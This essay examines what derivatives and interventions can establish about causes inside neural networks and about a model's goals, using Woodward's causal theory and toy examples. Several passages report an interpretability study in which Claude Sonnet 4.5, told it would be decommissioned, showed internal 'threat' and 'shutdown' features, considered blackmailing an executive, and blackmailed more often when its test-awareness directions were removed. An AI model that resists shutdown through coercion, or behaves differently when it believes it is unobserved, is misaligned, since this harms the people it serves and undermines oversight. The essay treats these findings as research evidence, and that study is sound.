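# What gradients and Jacobians can show about the causes of a model's behavior and about its goals

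## The question and the concepts it needs

Local sensitivity analysis measures how much a trained neural network's output changes when an input, or a number computed inside the network, changes by a very small amount. This measurement is a derivative. The software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives, so sensitivities are easy to compute even in very large networks. They are a standard tool of interpretability, the field that tries to explain why AI models produce the outputs they do.

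Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about a model's motives from these numerical measurements. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens. This method averages sensitivities over a thousand texts and uses them to turn a model's internal state into a short list of words that the state disposes the model to produce. The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, in a staged scenario where it acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails contain evidence that an executive is having an affair, and then an announcement that the same executive will decommission the assistant that day. At the announcement, before the model had produced any of its response, the lens listed "threat", "survival", "shutdown" and "preservation". The researchers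 describe the internal states in this stretch of text as carrying the model's "interpretation of the shutdown as an existential threat" and, a little later, its consideration of coercion.

Anyone who accepts that description could easily conclude that the model is trying to stay in operation. Whether the sensitivities support that conclusion, or even the description, depends on which causal claims they can establish. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation makes this question precise. On this account, X causes Y if changing X from outside, in the right way, would change Y, and citing X explains Y to the extent that it lets someone work out how Y would have differed if X had been different.

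### A network as a causal graph

A neural network is a chain of calculations, and a researcher can read that chain causally. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes out a small network as three equations. The first computes a layer of activations (the network's intermediate numbers) from the input X, the second computes another layer from the first, and the third computes the output Y from the second layer. Each equation describes a mechanism whose inputs determine its output, and not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each variable to whatever depends on it gives a causal graph. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) draw an arrow from A to B if, for some fixed setting of all the other variables, changing A from one value to another changes the result of the mechanism for B.

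A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The same text always produces the same scores. The only random step comes when the software draws the next token according to those scores.

The researcher still has to choose which variables the graph contains. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls anything between input and output a "mediator". A mediator can be a single neuron, a whole layer, or a direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons. Much recent work uses directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

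### Gradients and Jacobians

A network with two inputs, two activations and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

$$y_1 = 3h_1 - h_2, \qquad y_2 = h_1 + 2h_2$$

The function max(0, ·), common in real networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input (2, 1), the activations are 3 and 1, and the outputs are 8 and 5.

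Now raise $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1. The output $y_1$ goes from 8 to 8.2, a change of 2 for each unit of change in $x_1$. The value that this ratio approaches as the nudge shrinks towards zero is the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$, here 2. The same procedure with $x_2$ gives 4. The list of derivatives for one output, (2, 4), is its gradient. Stacking the gradients of both outputs gives the Jacobian matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input:

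$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The procedure can also be applied to activations instead of inputs. The Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the activations has rows (3, −1) and (1, 2). In a language model, researchers are usually interested in this kind of Jacobian, from one layer to a later one, which can have thousands of rows and columns.

A derivative describes a function's slope at one point, so it can mispredict the effect of a larger change. At the input (2, 1), the entry −1 in the matrix is the correct derivative of $y_2$ with respect to $x_2$. Multiplying it by the size of a change in $x_2$ gives a first-order estimate of the change in $y_2$. For an increase of 2, the estimate is that $y_2$ will fall from 5 to 3, but its true value at $x_2 = 3$ is 5. $y_2$ falls only until $x_2 = 2$, where the activation $h_2$ reaches zero and stops responding, and then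 it rises again.

### What counts as an intervention

A barometer falls before a storm, but turning its dial by hand doesn't cause one. To distinguish correlation from causation, *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) defines an intervention on X as an outside change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y. First, the intervention alone must fix the value of X, cutting X off from its usual causes. Second, it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. If a doctor gives patients a useless drug, a placebo effect may still speed their recovery, so the recovery is not evidence that the drug works. Third, the intervention must not be caused by something that affects Y by another route. If an experimenter checks the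 air pressure and sets a barometer dial to match, the dial will still predict storms, even though it doesn't cause them. Fourth, the intervention must leave the other causes of Y as they were. These conditions use causal words, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. But they concern the intervention and the other causes of Y, and a researcher can check them without already knowing whether X causes Y. As Woodward points out, this keeps the definition from being viciously circular.

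The small network shows what goes wrong when a change fails the test. Suppose we want to know how $h_2$ affects $y_1$. Moving the input $x_1$ from 2 to 4 raises $h_2$ from 1 to 3 and $y_1$ from 8 to 12. This doesn't show that $h_2$ increases $y_1$, because $x_1$ also acts through $h_1$, so the change was not an intervention on $h_2$. Overwriting $h_2$ with 3 while $h_1$ stays at 3 lowers $y_1$ from 8 to 6.

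In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) applied Woodward's account to language models. They argued that a good test score does not show how a model reached its answers, and that even a complete mathematical description of the network only redescribes its behavior. They said an explanation has to identify which internal parts make a difference to what, as neuroscientists try to do with drugs, lesions and light-sensitive neurons.

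Neural networks are far easier to experiment on than brains or economies. A drug spreads beyond the part of the brain a researcher wants to affect, and a central bank cannot run the same year twice with two interest rates. In a network, a researcher can stop the calculation at some layer, replace one number and let the rest proceed. The new value does not depend on the variable's usual causes. It can affect the output only along the arrows that leave that variable, and everything that is not downstream keeps its old value. Running the same input again without the change gives a perfect control for comparison. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with "weather, brains, or economies" because researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables exactly. In a later chapter, *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner say that neuroscientists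 cannot currently expect this degree of control over living brains. They add that it typically requires full access to a model's internal weights, which companies often keep private.

This exactness applies only to the numbers, though. Geiger and colleagues observe that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since we can inspect every weight and activation. We still lack an account in terms that people understand. No number in the network is labeled "threat of shutdown", and an exact change to a vector can be a very inexact change to whatever the vector stands for.

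### Patching, ablation and steering

Most experiments on the inside of a model follow one scheme, which Mueller and colleagues write as an indirect effect:

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here x is the input, m is a measure of the output, and z is the mediator under study. In the normal run, z has its natural value $z_1$. In the other run, the researcher sets z to $z_2$. The symbol "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, shows that a value is set rather than observed.

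In patching, $z_2$ comes from a run on another input. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", which gives "Paris", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which gives "Berlin", and repeats that run with one component's activation replaced by its stored value from the France run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses for this answer.

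Asiaee expresses the result as a recovery score, with g standing for a measure such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin":

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}$$

"Clean" refers to the French run and "corr" (for corrupted) to the German one. If the measure is 4 on the clean run, −2 on the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the patch has recovered half of the original behavior.

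To ablate part of a model's computation, a researcher sets an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, or deletes one direction from a layer and leaves the rest. In the blackmail scenario, the Anthropic researchers' lens had listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as well as "threat" and "shutdown", which suggests the model may have registered that the situation was staged. When the researchers deleted the directions for about thirty words related to fakery and testing, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 without the deletion. This intervention provides much stronger evidence about causes than the word list alone. But it doesn't directly show what the "threat" and "shutdown" directions do, because the researchers didn't delete those.

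Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to push its behavior one way. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg on Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. The experimenters had found a direction that distinguished squares held by the current player from other squares. When they pushed the activations for an empty square along that direction, the model's predicted moves changed to fit a board where the current player already held that square.

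Researchers disagree somewhat about where derivatives belong among these methods. Millière and Buckner distinguish intervention from probing, which trains a second model to read a property off the activations, and from attribution, which scores parts of the input by their importance for the output. In their view, only intervention reveals causal structure, and gradient scores are a common form of attribution. Mueller and colleagues likewise class saliency maps as correlational. These maps typically use gradients to mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. The Anthropic researchers, by contrast, say that their Jacobians capture a "first-order causal effect". Both views are partly right, because computing a derivative doesn't set any variable to a new value, but the result is the effect per unit of an intervention as the size of that intervention approaches zero.

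### Four claims of increasing strength

Inferring a motive from a sensitivity involves four claims. Let X be an activation or direction inside the model, and let Y be a feature of the output, such as the score of a word that would begin a threat.

1. X makes a difference to Y here.
2. X makes a difference to Y in a stable way over a range of interventions and circumstances.
3. The variable that the researcher changed is the one that the explanation names, for example "threat of shutdown".
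4. The model has goal G, for example to stay in operation.

The minimal causal claim is that X makes a difference here. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) summarizes Woodward's view that two features are causally related if, given some background circumstance, some possible intervention on one changes the other. An intervention on X that changes the model's behavior on a single prompt is therefore enough to support the claim.

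*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about single cases as the hardest. It follows Pearl, who ranks "would this patient have recovered without the drug?" above questions about average effects. The ranking makes sense for patients, because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it. But a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without a specified change, so this kind of single-case claim is the easiest to check. It is harder to show that the answer holds for other prompts.

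The relationship between X and Y is stable, or invariant in Woodward's term, if it still holds when the change is larger or the circumstances differ. In the small network, the minimal claim was true of $x_2$ and $y_2$, but the relationship the derivative described stopped holding within two units. Anyone claiming stability also has to state the range the claim covers. Asiaee illustrates this with tests that randomly swap internal variables between two runs. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a much weaker claim than swapping each with probability 0.5, even if both results have the same name.

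A stable effect is not enough to name the variable, because a vector may shift the output reliably across thousands of prompts and still have the wrong label. If it represents the threat of shutdown, it should respond to such threats in any wording but not to other kinds of danger, and changing it should not affect unrelated content. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. The thirty or so words in the blackmail experiment raise the same difficulty, since "fake", "sham" and "mock" could reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested, or something broader, such as doubt about whether the emails are genuine.

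Naming a variable correctly does not establish that the model has a particular goal. A model that summarizes a news story about an AI system facing closure needs some variable for the threat of shutdown, but it does not need the goal of avoiding shutdown itself. Nor does a claim about a goal imply that any particular variable has been named correctly, because the model could pursue the same outcome through another variable. The blackmail case involves the stronger claim that the model tends towards blackmail *because* it has the goal of staying in operation, and that the "threat of shutdown" variable helps it pursue that goal. A goal here is an outcome that a system's behavior is organized to bring about even when circumstances change. The claim therefore extends beyond the emails in the scenario to cases where blackmail is impossible and a quite different action would keep the assistant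 running.

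## What a single derivative establishes

A nonzero derivative is enough to support the weakest of the four claims, that X makes a difference to Y here. The argument uses only the definition of a derivative. Suppose that the derivative of Y = f(X) at the current value x is c, and that c is not zero. As the change in X shrinks, the ratio of the change in Y to the change in X approaches c. So there must be some distance δ within which the ratio stays less than |c|/2 away from c, and therefore cannot be zero. For every change h with 0 < |h| < δ,

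$$|f(x+h) - f(x)| > \tfrac{1}{2}\,|c|\,|h| > 0$$

A researcher can make such a change by overwriting X and letting the rest of the calculation run, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense. So at least one intervention on X would change Y, which is all the minimal causal claim requires. In the small network of the previous section, the derivative of $y_2$ with respect to $x_2$ was −1 at the input (2, 1). There, δ can be as large as 1, because any change in $x_2$ smaller than 1 moves $y_2$ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

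The causal claim that a derivative supports is relative to a choice of variables. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) gives Woodward's definition of a direct cause: X is a direct cause of Y, with respect to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability distribution while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. A partial derivative fits this definition closely because it describes how Y responds when one variable changes and the others keep their actual values.

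The choice of Y matters as much. A language model's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. If an activation raises every logit by the same amount, the derivative of each logit with respect to that activation is nonzero, but the activation has no effect on the probability of any word.

When X is a vector, the claim is only that changing X in some direction would change the output. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) score each token of a prompt by the length of the gradient of an output with respect to that token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. This length is the output's rate of change in the direction that increases it fastest. In the small network, the gradient of $y_1$ at (2, 1) is (2, 4), with length about 4.47. A step of 0.1 along the gradient raises $y_1$ by 0.447, but a step in another direction, from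 (2, 1) to (2.2, 0.9), leaves $y_1$ at 8. Liu and colleagues trace the prediction "liberal" in a small Llama model to the token "Columbia". The score shows that some small change to the vector for "Columbia" would change the logit of "liberal", but not that replacing "Columbia" with the name of another university would.

Nearly every earlier token in a prompt can affect the next prediction by some route, so nearly every one will have a nonzero derivative. A nonzero derivative therefore doesn't show which token mattered most, which is what people who use these derivatives usually want to know.

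### Why a zero derivative does not show that there is no effect

The argument doesn't run in reverse. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

At z = 10, the logistic sigmoid has a value of 0.99995 and a derivative of about 0.000045. The first-order estimate is that lowering z to 0 would reduce the value by 0.00045, but the true reduction is almost 0.5. The estimate is poor because the curve is nearly flat at z = 10, which researchers call saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of methods that score input features, gives a similar example. The function $1 - e^{-5x}$ has a derivative of only 0.034 at x = 1, although moving x from 0 to 1 raises the function from 0 to 0.993.

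Both derivatives are nonzero, so strictly they both support the minimal claim. Treating a tiny derivative as zero is a mistake, and rounding sometimes does this automatically. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid with an input of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so the usual formula for its derivative, σ(1 − σ), gives exactly 0. The derivative of max(0, x) can be exactly 0 even without rounding. At x = −1 the derivative is 0, and no change smaller than 1 has any effect, but raising x to 2 raises the output to 2.

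A derivative of exactly zero does not rule out effects from even very small interventions. The function $x^3$ has a derivative of 0 at x = 0, yet any change in x from 0, however small, changes the output. Setting x to 0.1 gives 0.001, and setting it to 2 gives 8. The derivative is zero because, as the change in x gets smaller, the change in the output shrinks faster.

Liu and colleagues ran into this when they set out to measure how much a change to one token shifts a language model's whole set of next-word probabilities. The natural measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With no change to the token, the divergence is at its minimum, so its derivative there is zero for every token in every prompt.

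A vocabulary of two words shows the size of what the derivative leaves out. Suppose both words have probability 0.5 and an intervention raises the logit of one of them by δ. The divergence is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \delta^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{8}$$

For δ = 0.2 that is 0.005, and doubling the intervention makes it four times as large. Liu and colleagues therefore used the second-order term, which they could still compute with one backward pass through the network, as for an ordinary gradient. Under the same intervention, however, the probability of the favored word has a derivative of 0.25, so whether the derivative is zero depends here on which feature of the output the researcher chose to measure.

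### Direct and total effects

Effects can also cancel. Take a graph of three variables in which X affects Y directly and also through M:

$$M = 2X, \qquad Y = 3M + X$$

At X = 1, M is 2 and Y is 7. If a researcher sets X to 2 and lets M respond, M becomes 4 and Y becomes 14. If the researcher sets X to 2 and also holds M at 2, Y becomes only 8. The chain rule relates the two results:

$$\frac{dY}{dX} = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial X} + \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\,\frac{dM}{dX} = 1 + 3 \times 2 = 7$$

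The total derivative on the left is the total effect per unit of X. The partial derivative, 1, is the direct effect, and the product, 6, is the effect through M.

If the second equation is instead Y = 3M − 6X, the total derivative is −6 + 6 = 0, and Y stays at 0 for every value of X. But if a researcher holds M at 2 and raises X from 1 to 2, Y falls from 0 to −6. X is therefore a direct cause of Y by Woodward's definition, even though it has no total effect on Y. The survey *Metaphysics of Causation* lists total, contributing, direct and indirect causes as separate concepts.

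Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* that exact cancellation has measure zero in linear models with Gaussian noise, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce it. Near-cancellation does not require such precise coefficients, and it can also hide a large direct effect. With −5.9 in place of −6, the total derivative is 0.1 and the direct effect is 59 times as large in magnitude. In a nonlinear network, the slopes of the paths vary with the input, so they can cancel at one input and not at another. If M = X² and Y = M − 2X, the total derivative is 0 at X = 1 and 4 at X = 3.

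Anyone reporting a sensitivity should therefore say which derivative it is. Differentiating a language model's output with respect to an activation normally gives the total derivative, because the computation follows every route through the later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tests a version that freezes the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. Freezing them removes the routes on which a change to the activation would alter those weights. The paper reports that its qualitative results still held.

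Whether an effect is direct also depends on how much of the network the graph includes. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) removes the hidden layers from the graph by substituting each equation into the next until only inputs and outputs remain. An effect that ran through thousands of neurons in the full graph is direct in the reduced one, even though the network itself hasn't changed.

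Their simplification assumes that the inputs don't cause one another, which fails when a network's output becomes part of its next input. In an experiment on aircraft data, Chattopadhyay and colleagues handled this by setting one value and then letting the network simulate the rest of the flight. The assumption also fails for a language model writing a reply, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input. A derivative for a late word, computed with the earlier words fixed, omits any effect the intervention would have through changes to those earlier words. Ordinary differentiation can't capture that effect, because the choice of a word jumps from one option to another and has no useful slope.

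### Whether a causal effect has to be an average

Chattopadhyay and colleagues think even accurate gradients are the wrong tool for causal questions. Their example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (5, 1000), where the output is 5000. The derivative is 1000 with respect to $x_1$ and 5 with respect to $x_2$. By this measure $x_1$ has the stronger influence, but they write that "in reality" $x_2$ contributes more.

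It isn't obvious that the input with the larger derivative contributed more to the output. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$, with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1000$. Adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the output by 1000, and adding 1 to $x_2$ raises it by 5, as the gradient predicts. But increasing either input by 1 percent raises the output by 50, and setting either to 0 lowers it by 5000. Setting $x_1$ to 1 lowers the output by 4000, while setting $x_2$ to 1 lowers it by 4995, so by this measure $x_2$ contributed more. Which input contributed more therefore depends on the alternative values chosen for comparison as well as on the function. Chattopadhyay and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they accept that gradients can show how much perturbing an input would affect the output, but they deny that gradients can determine which input influenced it.

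They propose an average causal effect instead. For an input $x_i$ set to the value α, it is

$$ACE = E[\,y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)\,] - \text{baseline}$$

The first term is the expected output when a researcher sets $x_i$ to α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the average of that term over the range of $x_i$. Suppose $x_1$ varies evenly between 0 and 10 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1000, independently. Setting $x_1$ to 5 gives an effect of 5 × 500 − 5 × 500 = 0. Setting $x_2$ to 1000 gives 5 × 1000 − 5 × 500 = 2500. The average effect agrees with their conclusion, but partly because 5 happens to be the middle of the range for $x_1$.

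If $x_2$ instead varies between −1000 and 1000 with a mean of 0, the expected output is 0 for every value of $x_1$, so the average causal effect of $x_1$ is 0 everywhere. But at (5, 1000), adding 1 to $x_1$ still adds 1000 to the output, which makes $x_1$ a cause of the output by Woodward's minimal condition. So causation can't require a nonzero average effect across circumstances.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own definition of an individual causal effect supports counting gradients as causal. They define it as the difference, for one particular input, between the output with $x_i$ set to a new value and the output with no intervention. For very small changes, this difference per unit of change is the partial derivative. Their objection is therefore better read as one about scope, since an individual effect depends on the values of the other inputs and may be unrepresentative.

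At (5, 0) the derivative of $x_1 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is 0, and no intervention on $x_1$ will change the output while $x_2$ stays at 0. A researcher who looked only at this input would miss a dependence that averaging the derivative over $x_2$ from 0 to 1000 would reveal. The Jacobian lens uses an average for a related reason. According to the paper that introduced it, a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with its particular use of that concept in the prompt. But the average keeps the signs of the derivatives, so a direction that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half would average to zero.

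An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues shows that the two kinds of result can differ in a trained network. They generated sequences of numbers in two classes. The first three numbers clustered around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest were noise. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one number at a time, learned to classify them with 98.94 percent accuracy. The average causal effect they calculated was positive for the first two numbers and zero for the third. To check, they replaced each number in turn with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed the network's answer 1,956 times, replacing the second changed it 9 times, and replacing the third never changed it.

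Integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, gave the third number a positive score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat this as an error and say that the network doesn't use the third number. But a positive total requires a nonzero derivative somewhere on the path, so the third number must affect the output at some inputs, even if only slightly and at inputs unlike those tested. This is compatible with the finding that the third number never changed the classification in the tests.

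### The network and the world

Sarpong and Commey go further and classify all gradient-based methods as associational. They say these methods become causal only under assumptions about the process that generated the data. Liu and colleagues discuss the same kind of derivative, but they side with the Anthropic researchers and call their own gradient scores "causal attribution".

Most of the disagreement disappears once the causal claim specifies its cause and its effect. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use separate symbols for a true feature, such as an applicant's income, and the number entered into the algorithm, such as the figure in the income field. The entered numbers cause the algorithm's output, whatever the causal relations among the applicant's actual income, savings and age. Janzing and colleagues need no other causal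 knowledge to calculate the effect of changing an entry.

An algorithm that takes two inputs and returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, illustrates the difference between observing an input and setting it. In the data, both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always match. The second input therefore predicts the output perfectly, and any purely associational measure must treat it as informative. Suppose both are 1. Before either value is known, the expected output is ½, and learning $x_2$ raises it to 1. If $x_1$ is already known, learning $x_2$ adds nothing. Averaging these two contributions gives $x_2$ a Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit, of ¼. If a researcher sets $x_2$ instead of observing it, the expected output doesn't change and the credit is 0. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_2$ is also 0, so on this test it matches the interventional result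 rather than the associational one.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports a practical example of the contrast, using a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The researchers replaced up to ten of an applicant's features with average values, in the order given by each kind of Shapley value. Following the interventional values lowered the predicted odds of default much more than following the observational ones. This is evidence only about the prediction, since an applicant who altered the same entries would get a better score but might be no more likely to repay.

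A network trained to forecast storms from barometer readings shows the difference between causal effects on a model's output and causal effects in the world. The derivative of its forecast with respect to the reading is nonzero, and changing the reading changes the forecast but not the weather. Sarpong and Commey correctly warn that attribution methods "do not compute causal effects on the world". *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) likewise holds that the effect of changing a model's input does not, in general, reveal causation in real life.

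Sarpong and Commey list several claims that no standard method supports without strong assumptions about the data. Two of them are that a feature caused the prediction and that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the stated amount. If "feature" means the number entered into the network, both claims are about the network alone, and anyone with access to it can test them by running it again with a different number. A gradient can still fail to support them, for reasons unrelated to the data. In their saturation example, lowering x by 1 changes the output by 0.993, not by the 0.034 that the gradient implies, because the function is curved.

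With enough assumptions, derivatives can also support conclusions about the world. Wang and colleagues studied networks that forecast several quantities from their past values. They proved that one quantity directly causes another at a given delay exactly when a certain average of squared derivatives is above zero. These are derivatives of the log-probability of the later value, given the past. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from canceling. In the product example, with $x_2$ between −1000 and 1000, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ averages 0, but its square averages about 333,000.

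The proof needs four assumptions. Hidden factors must not create misleading dependence between a quantity and things that don't cause it. Causes must act with a delay. The network's window must reach back far enough to include every cause. Causal effects must not cancel exactly. The theorem is about the true probabilities, so a forecaster must also have learned them. In practice, Wang and colleagues replaced the raw derivatives with a related relevance score, and their method matched or beat standard ones in simulations where they knew the true causes. The barometer network violates the first assumption if its inputs leave out air pressure, which drives both the reading and the storm.

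Claims about a language model's motives start inside the network, so this step doesn't require the assumptions that Wang and colleagues need. If the logit of a threatening word has a nonzero derivative along some direction in the activations on the prompt about the assistant's shutdown, then some small change along that direction would change the logit on that prompt, whatever the training data were like. Explaining how the model came to depend on that direction, for instance by citing stories in its training data about machines that resist being switched off, would also require evidence about the training process.

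## From one point to a range: invariance under larger interventions

A nonzero derivative guarantees that some small change to an activation would change the output, but it doesn't show how small that change must be. It might have to be smaller than any change a researcher would make or rewording a prompt would cause. The second of the four claims requires a relationship that is invariant over a wider range, and much of Woodward's work concerns how wide that range must be for the relationship to explain anything.

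### Invariance and explanatory depth

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalization invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables in it. Holding under other kinds of change is not enough. In his example, all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 happened to be dimes. That would still have been true if Mars had been elsewhere in its orbit. But dropping a penny into the pocket would not have turned it into a dime, so a coin's being in the pocket doesn't explain why it is a dime.

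The distinction between generalizations that are invariant and those that are not doesn't match the distinction between laws and accidents. Many philosophers had held that every true generalization is either a law or an accident, and that explanations must cite laws. The relation between a car's gas pedal and its speed is hardly a law, but by Woodward's standard it can explain causally, because it describes how changing one thing would change another. It may well be a law that nothing can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it, but this law doesn't describe how changing one thing would change another, so it cannot explain causally by the same standard.

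Woodward takes the gas pedal example from a 1944 work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a driver could measure fairly precisely how the car's top speed depends on the pedal's position. The relation would fail on a hill, in a headwind, after a mechanic adjusted the engine, or if the driver pressed the pedal hard enough to break it. Within those limits, Woodward says, the pedal's position explains the speed, but only shallowly. The engineering principles of the engine would hold through all these changes, so they explain the speed more deeply.

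Range matters because an explanation, on this account, lets someone work out what would have happened under other conditions, and it can do that only where its generalization still holds. The ideal gas law explains the pressure in a tank partly because it also gives the pressure at other temperatures. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, has a wider range because it holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some conditions where that law fails. Often neither of two ranges contains the other, and then researchers have to decide which changes matter most in their field. Physicists, for example, expect fundamental laws to hold at any place and time. For a language model, the changes to consider include rewordings of a prompt and arbitrary changes to an activation vector, and a relationship could hold under one and fail under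 the other.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use range to define explanatory depth. They list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. Two of these are holding over a larger range of values and depending less on how someone changes those values. For example, a plant's height may rise with the total water it receives, but not if a gardener gives it all the water on the last day of the season. Perhaps the most fundamental improvement, they say, is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration, with the Earth's mass and radius as background conditions. Newton's laws make mass and radius variables, so they also cover what would happen if those were different.

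Depth in this sense is separate from scope, the number of systems a generalization covers. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine one neural circuit found in animals from snails to humans and another found in a single species of snail. Generalizations about the first circuit cover more animals, but those about the second could be invariant under exactly the same interventions. Similarly, finding a nonzero derivative on ten thousand prompts increases the scope of a claim, but on each prompt the claim may still cover only tiny changes.

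They also rule out relationships that hold only at scattered points. Their example is a doctored version of Galileo's law, with a as its constant:

$$h + (h - h_0)(h - h_1)\cdots(h - h_n) = at^2$$

The formula gives the right time of fall at the heights $h_0$ to $h_n$, where the added product is zero, but the wrong time at the heights between them. Hitchcock and Woodward compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day and deny that it explains anything. They propose that an explanatory relationship must hold under every intervention that moves its variables to new values within some neighborhood of the actual ones.

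### Sensitive and insensitive causes

A relationship can also fail because something else changes while X and Y stay within their usual values. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) calls a causal claim sensitive if it would fail under modest changes to the background conditions. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and it shatters. It would also have shattered at a slightly different time of day or in a light wind. Now suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch too, but it would not have depended on it if Billy had made no promise.

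The philosopher David Lewis gives an example with a much longer chain. He writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The person who would have had that job takes another, and so on, until people meet and marry who otherwise wouldn't have. Their descendants would never have lived without the letter, so their descendants' deaths depend on it. Woodward reports that some people deny that such relationships are causal, while others accept them as causal but find them misleading or shallow. He doesn't say which reaction is right.

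The product $x_1x_2$ from the previous section shows how sensitivity differs from a narrow range of invariance. At (5, 1000), the effect of $x_1$ per unit of change is exactly the same for changes to $x_1$ of any size. But this effect is sensitive to $x_2$ and reverses if $x_2$ becomes negative. The full equation doesn't have this weakness, because it includes $x_2$ as a variable.

Woodward remarks that a being who knew every law and every initial condition, and could calculate without limit, would have little use for judgments of sensitivity. A researcher with a network's weights is in a similar position for any one prompt, because they can rerun the network under changed conditions. But nobody can run it on every possible prompt, so the researcher still needs to know which findings from one prompt are likely to hold for others.

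### Three agents and a coin

A simple example shows how much a derivative can leave out. Each of three agents moves along a line with a coin at c and a wall at w. At each step, an agent at position x computes a number between −1 and 1 and moves by that amount, to the right if the number is positive. The agents' rules for computing this number use tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid but with values from −1 to 1. The table gives the results for agents at x = 0 with the wall at 5.

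| Agent | Rule | Output with coin at 5 | Derivative with respect to c, coin at 5 | Output with coin at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tanh(c − x) | 0.9999 | 0.00018 | −0.9999 |
| B | tanh(w − x) | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| C | tanh(\|c − x\|) | 0.9999 | 0.00018 | 0.9999 |

With the coin at 5, all three agents move right at almost full speed. The derivative of the output with respect to the agent's own position is −0.00018 for all of them, so it doesn't distinguish them. The derivative with respect to the coin's position is different for B than for the other two, but only slightly, because tanh is saturated there.

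If we move the coin to −5, only A turns around. B still heads for the wall. C responds to the coin's distance, not its direction, so it walks away from the coin as fast as it previously approached it.

When the coin is to the right of the agent, c − x is positive and equals its absolute value, so A and C compute the same function and their derivatives of every order agree. No analysis of small changes around such a point can tell the two agents apart. A researcher could assume that the output is an analytic function, meaning roughly that its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. Extrapolating from c = 5 would then give the right answer for A but the wrong one for C.

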